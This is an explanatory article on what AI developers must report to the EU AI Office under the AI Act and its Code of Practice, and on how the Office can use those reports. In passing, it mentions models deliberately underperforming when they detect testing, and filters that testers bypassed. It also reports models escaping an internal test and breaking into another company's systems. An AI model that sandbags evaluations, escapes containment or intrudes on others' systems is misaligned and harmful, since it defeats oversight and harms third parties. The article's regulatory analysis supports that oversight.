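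The report must also specify how the company wants the model to behave, including which principles it should follow, how it should weigh conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse to help with. It must include the system prompt, meaning the instructions and background information the model receives before a user starts a conversation. The Office can compare these intentions with the test results later in the report.

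Measure 7.2 contains the main argument. The company must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and explain what safety margin it has left. The margin has to allow for the possibility that:

- the model becomes more capable after the tests
- the tests underestimated the model
- users find ways around the safeguards

As an example of such a margin, OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a capability threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

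The company must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. Suppose a company considers a model's hacking skills acceptable because the model can't work for long without human help. If a new tool lets the model work alone for days, that reason no longer applies and the company has to update the report. A specific list makes it much easier for the Office to tell when an update is due.

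Finally, the company describes how it decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators or others influenced the decision. If it considers the model's risks unacceptable, Measure 4.2 says it must reduce them to an acceptable level before releasing it, and hold back or restrict the model as necessary.

### Risks, tests and safeguards

Measure 7.3 is the longest part and contains most of the evidence. The company explains how it chose the risks it examined, how each one could lead to harm, and how likely and how severe that harm would be. The estimates can be numbers, such as a range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros, or labels, such as "moderate" or "critical".

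For each risk, the company compares the model when its safeguards are in place with the model when it is "fully elicited". Elicitation means trying to bring out everything a model can do, for example by giving it better tools, more computing power or additional training. Testers should be at least as good at this as the people who might misuse the model. They must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately does badly because it detects that it is being tested.

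The company must include all test results that help in understanding the systemic risks. For each test, it explains the tasks, how it ran and scored them, and how the scores compare with those of people and other versions of the model. It also describes the access and resources its testers had. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for designing, running and analysing most evaluations.

For each relevant test, the company must include in its report at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. It also includes any other examples that strongly influenced its conclusions. These let the Office's staff see whether a model failed because the task was too hard, because it refused to answer or because of a software fault. Five samples can easily miss a problem. If a fault affected 10% of the runs, there would be about a 59% chance (0.9^5) that none of the five showed it.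 The Office can ask for more samples, and the company must then provide them.

The report also describes the safeguards and their limitations. Safeguards can include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, and giving access only to approved users at first. The company must explain how well its safeguards hold up when people try to defeat them.

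Security measures protect the model from theft and unauthorised access. The company sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it aims to withstand. At a minimum, these include insiders and outside groups without state backing. Samwald and colleagues define such a group as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. If the company doesn't use one of the standard security measures in the Code, it must explain how its alternative achieves the same objective. A model less capable than one anybody can download is exempt from the security commitment, since stealing it would gain an attacker little.

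The last part covers the next six months. The company outlines how it intends to develop the model further (including with the help of other AI systems), how later models may differ, and which new safeguards it plans. Together with the tier forecasts, this gives the Office some idea of what the company will release next.

### Outside evaluators and changes to the risk landscape

A signatory normally has to test its model internally and let independent evaluators test it too. Under Measure 7.4, its Model Report includes any available reports from these evaluators and from independent security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluators decide whether to publish their findings, and the signatory doesn't have to agree with those findings. The signatory must also explain why it chose those evaluators.

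A company doesn't need outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is similar to one already considered safe, under rules explained below. The second is when the company searched early and found nobody suitable, for example through a public call for evaluators open for 20 business days. In the second case, the company has to take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, and use the report to justify the lack of outside tests.

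Evaluators must know the subject, have experience testing models and be able to keep information secure. They must not depend on the company financially or be under its control when they reach their conclusions. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on how to put these requirements into practice.

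OpenAI's public document states only that the company "may" seek input from outside experts, possibly including independent evaluators. As a signatory, OpenAI must do so unless one of the two exceptions applies.

Under Measure 7.5, companies report information that matters beyond the model itself. For example, a company may have found a new way to make models more capable, an architecture that needs far less computing power, or a training method that works well across many separate locations. The last two could make it easier for other developers to build dangerous models. Another example in the Code is a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to read, which matters because some safeguards rely on reading it. Companies usually keep findings like these secret, so the Office might not otherwise learn of them until a competitor made the same discovery.

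Small and medium-sized companies can give less detail in their Model Reports if they lack the staff or money for more. Any signatory can cover several models in one report if the Office couldn't understand the assessment of one without the others.

### Deadlines and updates

Under Commitment 7 of the Code, a company must create the Model Report before placing a model on the market, but Measure 7.7 only requires it to give the Office access "by the time" the model goes on the market, so sending the report on launch day is enough. Some summaries get this date slightly wrong. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) states that signatories must submit the report before placing a model on the market, and the overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu also has it arriving before release.

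The company can also send the full report up to 15 business days late if the company sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith. The interim report must give the company's reasons for going ahead (Measure 7.2) and any changes to the risk landscape (Measure 7.5), but it doesn't have to include the test results. The public may therefore be using the model for up to three weeks before the Office sees most of the evidence behind the company's conclusion.

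| What the signatory must do | Deadline | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the Framework | Within four weeks of the notification, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market | 1.1 |
| Give the Office the Framework or an update to it | Within five business days of confirming it | 1.4 |
| Assess the Framework | Every 12 months after placing the model on the market, or sooner if there are grounds | 1.3 |
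| Give the Office the Model Report | By the time the model goes on the market | 7.7 |
| Give the Office the full report after an interim one | Up to 15 business days later than the normal deadline | 7.7 |
| Update the report when the case for accepting the risks no longer holds | Within a reasonable time of learning this | 7.6 |
| Update the report because of a deliberate change to the model | Before making the change available on the market | 7.6 |
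| Update the report on one of its most capable models | At least every six months | 7.6 |
| Give the Office an updated report | Within five business days of confirming the update | 7.7 |

A company must send the Office both documents without redactions, except where national security law requires it to black out parts of a Model Report. It can also publish the full report and send the Office a link.

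A signatory must update its report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined its case for accepting the risks. This can happen when further training or new tools make the model more capable, when people start using it in unexpected ways, when it is involved in a serious incident or near miss, or when new research shows that the original tests were unreliable. After a serious incident, the signatory also sends the Office a separate incident report.

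Outside researchers can supply some of this evidence. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give enough independent evaluators free access to the released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators can publish what they find, and if they follow the rules on responsible disclosure, the signatory normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

The six-month rule applies only to a company's most capable models on the market. Even for these models, no update is necessary if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, if the company will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk the company has identified.

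OpenAI describes this commitment more loosely. Every six months it will "determine whether" to update the report, and it won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". Under the Code, any change in the model's capabilities or in how it tends to behave requires an update, unless another exception applies. OpenAI might still follow the Code, but its own description would let it skip updates the Code requires.

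### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Companies often release a smaller or cheaper model that is no more dangerous than one they already sell. Appendix 2 of the Code saves them from repeating much of the work for these models. The company compares the new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time.

The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or have passed a full assessment and been covered by a Model Report to the Office. The company must know enough about the model and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A company automatically meets the knowledge requirement for its own models. It can use another developer's model only if it has enough information to assess that model's risks fully, which will be rare.

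The new model qualifies for a particular risk if it meets all of these conditions:

- the company foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause that kind of harm
- the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences
- nothing else about the model suggests a material increase in risk

The company can ignore small gains in capability if they don't materially increase the risk. It must leave a wide enough margin for measurement errors and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model.

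For a risk where the model qualifies, the company doesn't need outside evaluators before release and doesn't have to give them free access afterwards. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report, and it can skip the six-monthly updates if the model qualifies for every risk. It still has to send the Office a Model Report explaining why both models meet the criteria. If the reference model later turns out not to be safe, the company has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped.

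The exemption makes sense for a weaker version of a well-tested model. But a pre-Code model can serve as the reference even if it never went through the Code's assessment. Nothing in the criteria stops a company from also using a similarly safe model as the reference for the next one, once it has assessed the risks and sent a report. Over several releases, small increases in risk that were each reasonable to ignore could add up. The Office would have to compare the latest model with the first one to notice the total.

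### One model from notification to first update

Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model from the previous section is the company's first systemic-risk model, and the company has signed the Code. Training starts on Monday 11 January 2027. The company releases the model on 1 June and adds a web-browsing tool in September. The company uses all the time the rules allow.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
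| 11 January 2027 | The company fixes its plan and starts training |
| 25 January | The notification is due |
| 15 February | The main training run ends |
| 22 February | The company must have confirmed its Framework |
| 1 March | The AI Office must have the Framework |
| April and May | The company and outside evaluators test the model, and the company adds safeguards |
| 1 June | The model goes on the market, and the Model Report is due |
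| 22 June | The full report is due if the company sent an interim one on 1 June |
| 14 September | The company confirms an updated report covering the browsing tool |
| 15 September | The company makes the tool available |
| 21 September | The Office must have the updated report |
| 21 March 2028 | The next regular update is due |
| 1 June 2028 | The company must have assessed its Framework again |

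The Office learns about this model more than four months before release and receives the Framework three months before. It may see nothing about the test results until launch day. If the company sends an interim report, most of the results can arrive three weeks after launch.

For the September update, the company must finish its new risk assessment before it gives users the browsing tool, but it then has five business days to send the report. Users can therefore have the tool for six days before the Office receives the company's reasons for considering it safe. The company could also use the 15-day extension for this update, which would move the deadline for the full version to 12 October.

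If the company had made only minor improvements instead of adding the tool, the first update would have been due by 1 December 2027, six months after the original report. If it had changed nothing, it might not have owed an update on that date.

### What the provider keeps until the Office asks

Some of what the company must write down does not go to the AI Office. Annex XI of the Act lists the technical documentation that providers must keep, and the Transparency chapter of the Code turns this list into a template, the Model Documentation Form. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the form covers the model's technical specifications, training method, licence and intended uses, the source and volume of its training data, and the computing power and energy it used.

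Signatories fill in the form before placing a model on the market and keep it for at least ten years. The Office gets it only on request, by a deadline set in the request. Companies that build products on the model can also request the information they need, and signatories normally provide it within 14 days. xAI didn't sign the Transparency chapter, so it hasn't committed to using the form.

Measure 10.1 of the Safety and Security chapter adds more detailed records. They describe:

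- the model's architecture
- how the model fits into finished AI products, as far as the company knows
- the tests, their results and the strategy behind them
- the safety measures

The company must keep these for at least ten years after placing the model on the market. It also keeps track of its most important decisions about systemic risk and its reasons for choosing particular methods, but it doesn't have to store those records in one place and can compile them when the Office asks.

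The Model Report overlaps with these records but is often less detailed. For example, it must contain a "high-level" description of the architecture, while Measure 10.1 requires a "detailed" one. So an official who doubts something in a report can ask for a fuller account that should already exist, at least in pieces.

### What the public sees

Signatories don't have to publish their Model Reports or Frameworks in full. Measure 10.2 requires a signatory to publish summarised versions "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The signatory can leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A Model Report summary must describe in general terms the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards. The measure sets no publication date.

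The condition gives companies considerable discretion. Each company makes the first judgment about whether the public needs a particular summary to reduce a risk, and that need is difficult to show.

At least one company, OpenAI, has published what it describes as the publicly available summary of its Safety and Security Framework. This 20-page document, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), came out on 28 May 2026 and also serves as the company's safety framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It includes OpenAI's risk tiers for three of the four mandatory risks, but no forecasts of when the company's models will reach the next tier, which the Framework sent to the Office must contain.

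Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. It covers the same four kinds of risk and sorts them into tiers. The company presents it as its way of complying with the same California law and "other regulatory requirements", without naming the EU Code. It may well be based on the document that Anthropic gives the AI Office, but the company doesn't say so.

Both companies also publish system cards, long documents about the tests they have run on a new model. OpenAI states that it records its risk assessments in a Model Report and also publishes details of them in system cards or other reports. Anthropic also publishes separate Risk Reports every three to six months, explaining why it continues to develop and deploy its models. These publications give outsiders a reasonable idea of what a Model Report might contain, but outsiders can't tell from them whether the Model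 Reports sent to the Office are more candid.

### What the Office gets from providers outside the Code

A provider that hasn't signed the Safety and Security chapter has the same legal duties as a signatory, but no set format for showing the Office that it has met them.

In the gap analysis that the Commission suggests, the provider would show, for each of the Code's measures, that it either follows the measure or achieves the same result in another way. For instance, a company without risk tiers could explain how else it decides that a model is too dangerous to release.

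A thorough gap analysis might be as informative as a Model Report. But the provider hasn't committed to including random samples from its tests, attaching outside evaluators' reports, forecasting its next risk tier, describing its plans for the next six months or updating the analysis twice a year. If the company in the example above had not signed, the notification on 25 January would be the only document in the table that it still had to submit by a fixed date.

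The Office can request missing information, but it has to know what to ask for. Signatories provide much of this information without being asked. The difference matters most for Meta and the Chinese developers, because how much the Office learns about their models' risks will depend on what they choose to explain and how hard the Office presses for the rest.

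## What can the AI Office do with the information?

The AI Office can ask a developer for more information, test its model, and order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer. The Act has no approval step before release, so a developer that has sent its Model Report can launch the model without waiting for a reply.

These powers formally belong to the Commission, which entrusts the work to the AI Office (activeMind.legal, *Article 88*). National authorities can ask the Commission to use them when their own work requires it. An authority investigating a recruitment program, for example, may need to know how the model inside it behaves.

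### No approval before release

The Act doesn't require a company to request an evaluation before releasing a model, or to wait for the result of one. Press coverage can give the impression of a licensing procedure. For example, Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. That may well be possible, because the Act doesn't restrict evaluations to models already on the market, and the Commission's guidelines mention access requests "throughout the entire model lifecycle".

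When the Commission acknowledges receipt of a report, it confirms only the date the report arrived, not that it accepts the contents. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the procedural rules for model providers, the Commission can fine a company up to five years after a breach, or five years after the breach ends if it is a continuing one. A company therefore can't treat a year without a response as agreement.

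### Monitoring and complaints

Under Article 89, the Office monitors whether providers comply with the Act and whether signatories follow the Code. It needs no particular reason to do this. The European Commission encourages informal contact while a systemic-risk model is in training, and expects providers to report proactively.

The Office can check much more in a Model Report than in a notification, especially by comparing the report with the company's own Framework. For example, if the Framework requires identity checks for models in a certain risk tier, and the report describes a model in that tier that lacks them, the company has departed from its own policy.

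Companies that build products on the model can also provide information. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) invites them to report suspected breaches of Articles 53 to 55. It doesn't mention Article 52, which contains the notification duty. Complainants must identify themselves, which might deter a company that depends on the model. The Commission has a separate, anonymous tool for whistleblowers who have a professional connection to a provider.

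Members of the public can complain to a national authority. The Future of Life Institute thinks such a complaint could cover a model as well as a product, and could lead the authority to ask the Commission to act. It notes that nobody has yet confirmed this interpretation in practice.

### Requests for information

The Commission's first formal power is to demand the documentation that a provider keeps under Articles 53 and 55, or any other information it needs to assess compliance. It can do this without suspecting a breach. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The provider's lawyers may respond on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they submit.

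The Office can ask much better questions when it has a Model Report, such as why a test used fewer attempts than the company's earlier tests. If it had only a notification, it might ask for records of chip use to check the compute estimate.

The Office also has a good reason to ask formally for information that is already in a Model Report. Article 101 allows fines when a company "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", but it is not entirely clear whether this covers reports sent without a formal request. If the Office asks for the same information under Article 91, the fines clearly cover the answer.

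The Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company before it requests information, asks for access to a model or orders measures, but it doesn't have to. It sent its first requests for information under Article 91 in August 2026.

### Testing the model itself

The European Commission's *Article 92* gives the Office two grounds for evaluating a model, and it must consult the AI Board in both cases.

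The Office can test a model on two grounds. The first is to assess compliance when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The Office must have requested information first, so a thin Model Report alone isn't enough. The second is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel. This ground applies only to systemic-risk models and doesn't require an earlier request. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers as designed to escalate in sequence. The Office will probably use them that way normally, but the second ground lets it go straight to testing.

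For an evaluation, the Commission can request access through an API, an interface that lets other software send the model inputs and receive its outputs. It can also request source code. The procedural rules go further and list:

- the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is working
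- the kinds of access that the company's own employees have

The company must make sure that technical limits don't seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging, so that it can't see which tests the evaluators run and then train its model to pass them.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the Scientific Panel. When it assesses their independence, it must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify them. The company can object to an expert and give its reasons.

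A Model Report can save the evaluators a lot of time, because they can repeat a suspicious test or try what the company left out. A notification can help establish that the model is in the systemic-risk category, which the second ground requires.

### Orders to change or withdraw a model

*Article 93* allows the European Commission to "request" three kinds of measures from a company where "necessary and appropriate". These requests are in effect orders, because a company that doesn't comply risks a fine.

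The Commission can order a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the authorised representative. This power doesn't extend to Article 55, which contains the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk, or to Article 52. The Office therefore can't use it to make a company assess its model's risks properly, but it can still seek a fine for breaching Article 55 or use one of the other measures.

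The AI Office can order a provider to reduce a risk, but only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious, well-supported concern about a systemic risk at EU level. An alarming Model Report is not enough without that evaluation. The report mainly helps the Office decide what to evaluate and, later, which safeguards to demand.

The last measure is to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The text sets no further condition for this, which is odd because the measure is much more drastic than an order to improve a safeguard. In practice the Office would surely want an evaluation first, since it has to show that the measure is necessary and the company can go to court. A Commission spokesman said on 11 September 2026 that the Commission could take these steps "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall probably couldn't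 retrieve every copy of a model that people have already downloaded.

A company can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make these binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour.

### Fines

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

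The Commission can impose a fine if a provider intentionally or negligently:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act
- failed to answer a request for information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- failed to comply with a measure under Article 93
- failed to give access to a model for an evaluation

Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for all four grounds, although Christoph describes a lower maximum of 1% for failures to provide information or access. He also notes that the Article 101 limit is lower than those in the EU's data protection law (4%) and its law on large online platforms (6%).

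Failing to notify would probably come under the first ground. The Future of Life Institute considers it highly plausible that "the relevant provisions" include procedural duties such as notification. A notification might also prove that the company was late, if its date shows that the company waited until its model had crossed the threshold.

A Model Report can help or hurt a company when the Commission considers a fine. It may show that the company knew about a problem, which makes it harder to argue that a breach was neither intentional nor negligent. But the Commission must take commitments under a code of practice into account when it sets the fine, and under its guidelines, properly implementing them may be a mitigating factor. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

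### The Scientific Panel and its alerts

The Scientific Panel can prompt the AI Office to examine a model by issuing a qualified alert. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, it can do so if it has reason to suspect that the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The alert must give the facts and the Panel's reasons, and name a contact point at the provider.

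The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the detailed rules. An alert needs a majority of the Panel's members, or 31 votes on a panel of 60. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93. If it asks the Panel for more information, the two weeks start only when the alert is complete. It can also close the alert without acting. If it decides to act, it must inform the AI Board first, and a rapporteur and two other Panel members advise the Commission.

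The Panel doesn't automatically receive notifications or Model Reports. A rapporteur who needs confidential information for one of the Panel's tasks must get the support of a third of the members (20 people). The rapporteur must then convince the Office that the task would be impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than necessary. If the Office agrees, the Commission can send the company a request for information. Only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task, normally two, may read the answer, and only for a limited time.

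This protects trade secrets, but it complicates the vote on an alert. If three members have read the company's answer, at least 28 of the 31 votes must come from people who haven't. They can rely on public research and on hearings with outside experts, which three members can request. Still, an alert is probably better suited to a danger that researchers have noticed in a released model than to a problem hidden in a Model Report.

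Panel members can see much more if the Commission appoints them to evaluate a model, because they can then use whatever access the Commission has obtained.

### The procedural rules of 2026

The Commission adopted its procedural rules for model providers on 20 July 2026, and they entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They cover evaluations under Article 92 and fines under Article 101. In April, the industry group CCIA Europe had argued in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) that the draft needed "significant improvements".

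Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes with evidence. The company can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts blacked out. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full file, but they can't share what they learn with it. The Commission does not disclose its internal documents or the Scientific Panel's documents.

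The Commission can close a case if it finds no grounds for a fine. It can reopen the case if the company gave it misleading information or broke its binding commitments, or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly.

Requests for information, requests for model access and invitations to a structured dialogue all restart the five-year limit. If a breach ends on 1 June 2027 and the Commission sends a request about it on 1 June 2030, it has until June 2035 to impose a fine. Further steps could extend the deadline, but normally not beyond June 2037, ten years after the breach ended, plus any time spent in court.

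In an emergency, the Commission can also order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and the Commission must have evidence that at first sight shows an infringement. This is the closest thing to a veto over a release, but the Office has to learn about the problem in time. Since a Model Report may not arrive until launch day, the Office would often have to rely on the Framework, earlier conversations or a whistleblower.

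Companies may also challenge this power in court. Articles 92, 93 and 101 authorise the Commission to write detailed rules and safeguards for evaluations and fines, but they don't mention interim measures. A company could argue that a temporary sales ban goes beyond such rules and safeguards.

A separate set of rules, still in draft in November 2026, would cover proceedings under the new Articles 75c and 75d. These articles deal with AI systems, so the rules would apply to a chatbot, for example, but not to the model inside it. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the draft but asks for better protection of third parties who give the Commission information.

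### Who else may see the documents

The Office must keep what it receives confidential, including trade secrets and source code. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must protect it against cyberattacks and must delete it once they no longer need it. The article doesn't set a number of years, and the Office may have to keep old Model Reports for a long time because companies can justify a new model by comparing it with an earlier one.

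Some people outside the Office can receive parts of the information:

- National authorities can ask providers for technical documentation. If an authority can't finish investigating a high-risk product because it lacks information about the model inside, the AI Office must supply that information.
- Independent experts see what they need for an evaluation, and must keep it confidential.
- Regulators outside the EU can receive confidential information where this is necessary and a confidentiality agreement is in place.
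- Outside lawyers and experts defending a company may read documents from other companies, if these are in the Commission's file.

None of these routes automatically gives a national authority every Model Report. The AI Board hears about measures under Articles 91 to 93, but its members don't necessarily read the documents behind them.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) pointed out that trade secrets can still make enforcement harder. In fine proceedings, the Commission can require a company to justify each confidentiality claim, and can treat the information as non-confidential if the company doesn't. These rules mainly determine what the Commission may disclose. A company can't refuse to answer a request under Article 91 just because the answer contains a trade secret.

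Article 78 gives the public no way to read a Model Report. This is reasonable because an unredacted report could help people get around safeguards, and companies might be less candid if competitors could read it. But it also prevents outside researchers from finding mistakes in the report or judging whether the Office reacted properly. The Office may still issue warnings, and the Panel's secretariat must publish the Panel's opinions and recommendations unless they would reveal confidential information or harm the EU's strategic interests.

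### An example: a safeguard that failed a test

Suppose the company from the earlier examples releases its model on 1 June 2027 and sends the full Model Report that day. The report describes a filter meant to block requests for help with cyberattacks. Testers got past it in 12 of 40 attempts. The company released the model anyway, arguing that the model isn't good enough at hacking for this to matter and that the company monitors accounts for misuse.

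The Office has these options:

| Next step | What it needs first | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Informal questions | Nothing | The Office can make a formal request |
| Request for information | A stated purpose, such as checking compliance with Article 55 | Possible fine |
| Evaluation of the model | Insufficient answers to a formal request, or a systemic risk to investigate, and consultation of the AI Board | Possible fine |
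| Order to reduce the risk | A serious and substantiated concern arising from an evaluation | Possible fine |
| Order to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Reasons why this is necessary and appropriate | Possible fine |
| Interim measures | Urgency, a risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement | Unclear, as Article 101 doesn't mention them |
| Fine | An intentional or negligent breach, and a chance for the company to reply | The company can go to court |

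The failed test doesn't prove that the company broke the law. The Code requires companies to describe the limits of their safeguards, and a filter that fails 30% of the time might be acceptable if the model can't do much harm without it. The Office would first read the company's reasons for accepting the risk and check them against the Framework. If the Framework requires a stronger filter for this risk tier, the company hasn't met it, even if its argument sounds reasonable.

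In an informal exchange, the company might agree to fix the filter and retest it, which could end the matter. If it doesn't, the Office can formally ask for the records of all 40 attempts, any later tests and the documents managers based their decision on. These should show whether the testers used unusually clever tricks or whether an ordinary user could have done the same. They may also show that the company's monitoring would have caught the accounts involved.

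If the answers don't settle this, the Office can have experts test how often they can get past the released model's filter and how much the model then helps an attacker. If they succeed just as often, and the model completes attacks that the company had said it couldn't complete, that could justify an order to repair the filter and, until then, to offer the model's hacking abilities only to approved users. The Office has no basis for such an order if the model is of little use to attackers, even if the experts get past the filter.

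Withdrawal would be hard to defend if a better filter could solve the problem within days, but easier to justify if every repair failed or the company refused to make one. If criminals were already using the model to attack hospitals, the Office could consider interim measures without waiting for an evaluation. It would still need evidence of an apparent infringement, for example that the company had left a known danger unaddressed.

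To impose a fine, the Commission would have to show that the company's response to the risk breached Article 55. The Model Report proves that the company knew about the filter's weakness before release. The Commission would still need evidence that the remaining safeguards were inadequate, which could come from the company's records or the evaluation.

If the company had left the 12 failures out of its report, the Office might never have looked at the filter. But if the company then hid them when answering a formal request, it could be fined for that answer alone, even if the filter turned out not to matter.

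## Do the duties cover models that have not been released?

Some of the duties apply before release. A company that intends to release a large model must notify the Commission while still training it, and a signatory of the Code must look for systemic risks throughout development. The Model Report isn't due until release. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that a company only tests or uses itself. The question became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI models got out of an internal test and broke into another company's systems.

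### The exemption for research and testing

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, says this exemption covers experiments, planning, pre-training and the later training that improves a base model.

Read literally, the exemption would cancel the early notification, because a training run is a development activity. But Article 52 requires a company to notify once it knows that a model will cross the threshold, which would achieve little if the duty only began at release. Article 52 is probably best read as a specific exception to the exemption, covering models that a company intends to release. The Commission's guidelines fit this reading, because their first deadline applied to models in training only if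 the company intended to release them. A company that never plans to release its model can argue that it has no duty to notify.

Article 55 raises a similar problem because it also covers risks that stem from a model's development. In the Code's text, by Samwald and colleagues, signatories accept that they should manage risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including before release, for instance through quick tests scheduled in their Frameworks. Under Measure 4.2, they continue to develop or use a model only if they consider its risks acceptable. Their Frameworks must take into account the models they are developing or using, as well as those on the market.

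A signatory has therefore promised to be careful with an unreleased model, but not to tell the AI Office much about it. The Office receives the notification and the Framework, neither of which has to contain test results for that model. The Model Report must contain them, and it also covers past use, so the Office should eventually learn about months of internal use. If the company never releases the model, it does not have to submit a Model Report, unless internal use counts as placing the model on the market.

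### The argument that internal use counts

Researchers call this kind of use internal deployment. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) describes it as a company making a model available for use within the company. It may be temporary, as with GPT-4, which was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, or it may last for the model's whole life.

A company might use an unreleased model in its legal or personnel department, but researchers worry most about its use in AI research, where the model helps design and train its successors. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. California's law on frontier AI expressly covers the risks of internal use, while the AI Act doesn't mention internal deployment.

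Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may still apply to models that companies never release, and that companies can't assume otherwise. Pistillo sets out the legal steps for such an argument:

1. The Act applies to companies that put AI systems into service. Article 3(11) includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union".
2. A model can't do much work without other software, computing power and permission to use the company's files. A company that puts its model to work therefore builds it into an AI system.
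3. Under Recital 97, a company that builds its own model into its own system, and puts that system into service, should be considered to have placed the model on the market.
4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply from the first internal use.

Recital 97 makes an exception for models used in "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But according to the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". On this argument, the exception helps a company with a small in-house model but not one whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

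The Commission's guidelines support part of this. According to the law firm Freshfields, their examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that writes much of the code for a chatbot sold in Europe might meet that description, but one that only runs experiments would be harder to include.

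Article 2(6) contains a second exemption that could defeat the argument. It excludes models that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development", and a company could say that its AI research model has exactly that purpose. Pistillo considers the exemption narrow. A general-purpose model rarely has a sole purpose, and Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research.

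Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals law to separate the two kinds of research. That law defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance per year, and puts developing a product or scaling up its production in another category. Using a model to build the next commercial model looks more like product development, but there is no equivalent of the one-tonne limit for AI. He also notes that the EU's data protection law, which a company would naturally prefer as the comparison, defines scientific research much more broadly and includes technological development and privately funded work.

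### The argument that it doesn't

The opposing reading relies on the Act's scope. Article 2(1)(a) covers companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. The difference suggests that legislators left out models that a company uses without supplying them to anyone. Placing on the market also requires commercial activity, which doesn't seem to describe a company's engineers using their own model.

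Recital 97 may not overcome this, because a recital can't override an article. Pistillo relies on the same principle when he rejects a broader research exemption that Recital 109 seems to contain. He defends Recital 97 by arguing that it only clarifies what "placing on the market" means. A court might agree, or it could decide that the recital stretches the term too far.

Geography is another obstacle, because the definition refers to own use "in the Union" and most leading developers are American or Chinese. If engineers in San Francisco use a model on servers in the United States, it is hard to see what the company has put into service in the EU. Pistillo examines two other ways the Act might apply, one for systems whose users are in the EU and one for systems whose output people use there. Both concern AI systems, so the argument still needs Recital 97 to cover the model inside the system.

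Pistillo's best reply is that the opposing reading has odd results. Under that reading, the Act could apply to an internal system built on a small, specialised model but not to one built on the company's most capable general-purpose model, which could do far more harm.

I expect the wording to favour a company that uses a model only for research outside the EU. The Commission has a better case when the model helps to produce something the company sells in Europe, because the Commission's guidelines then support it. So a company that will never release its model probably has to notify only if its internal use goes beyond research in this way.

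### What counts as a serious incident

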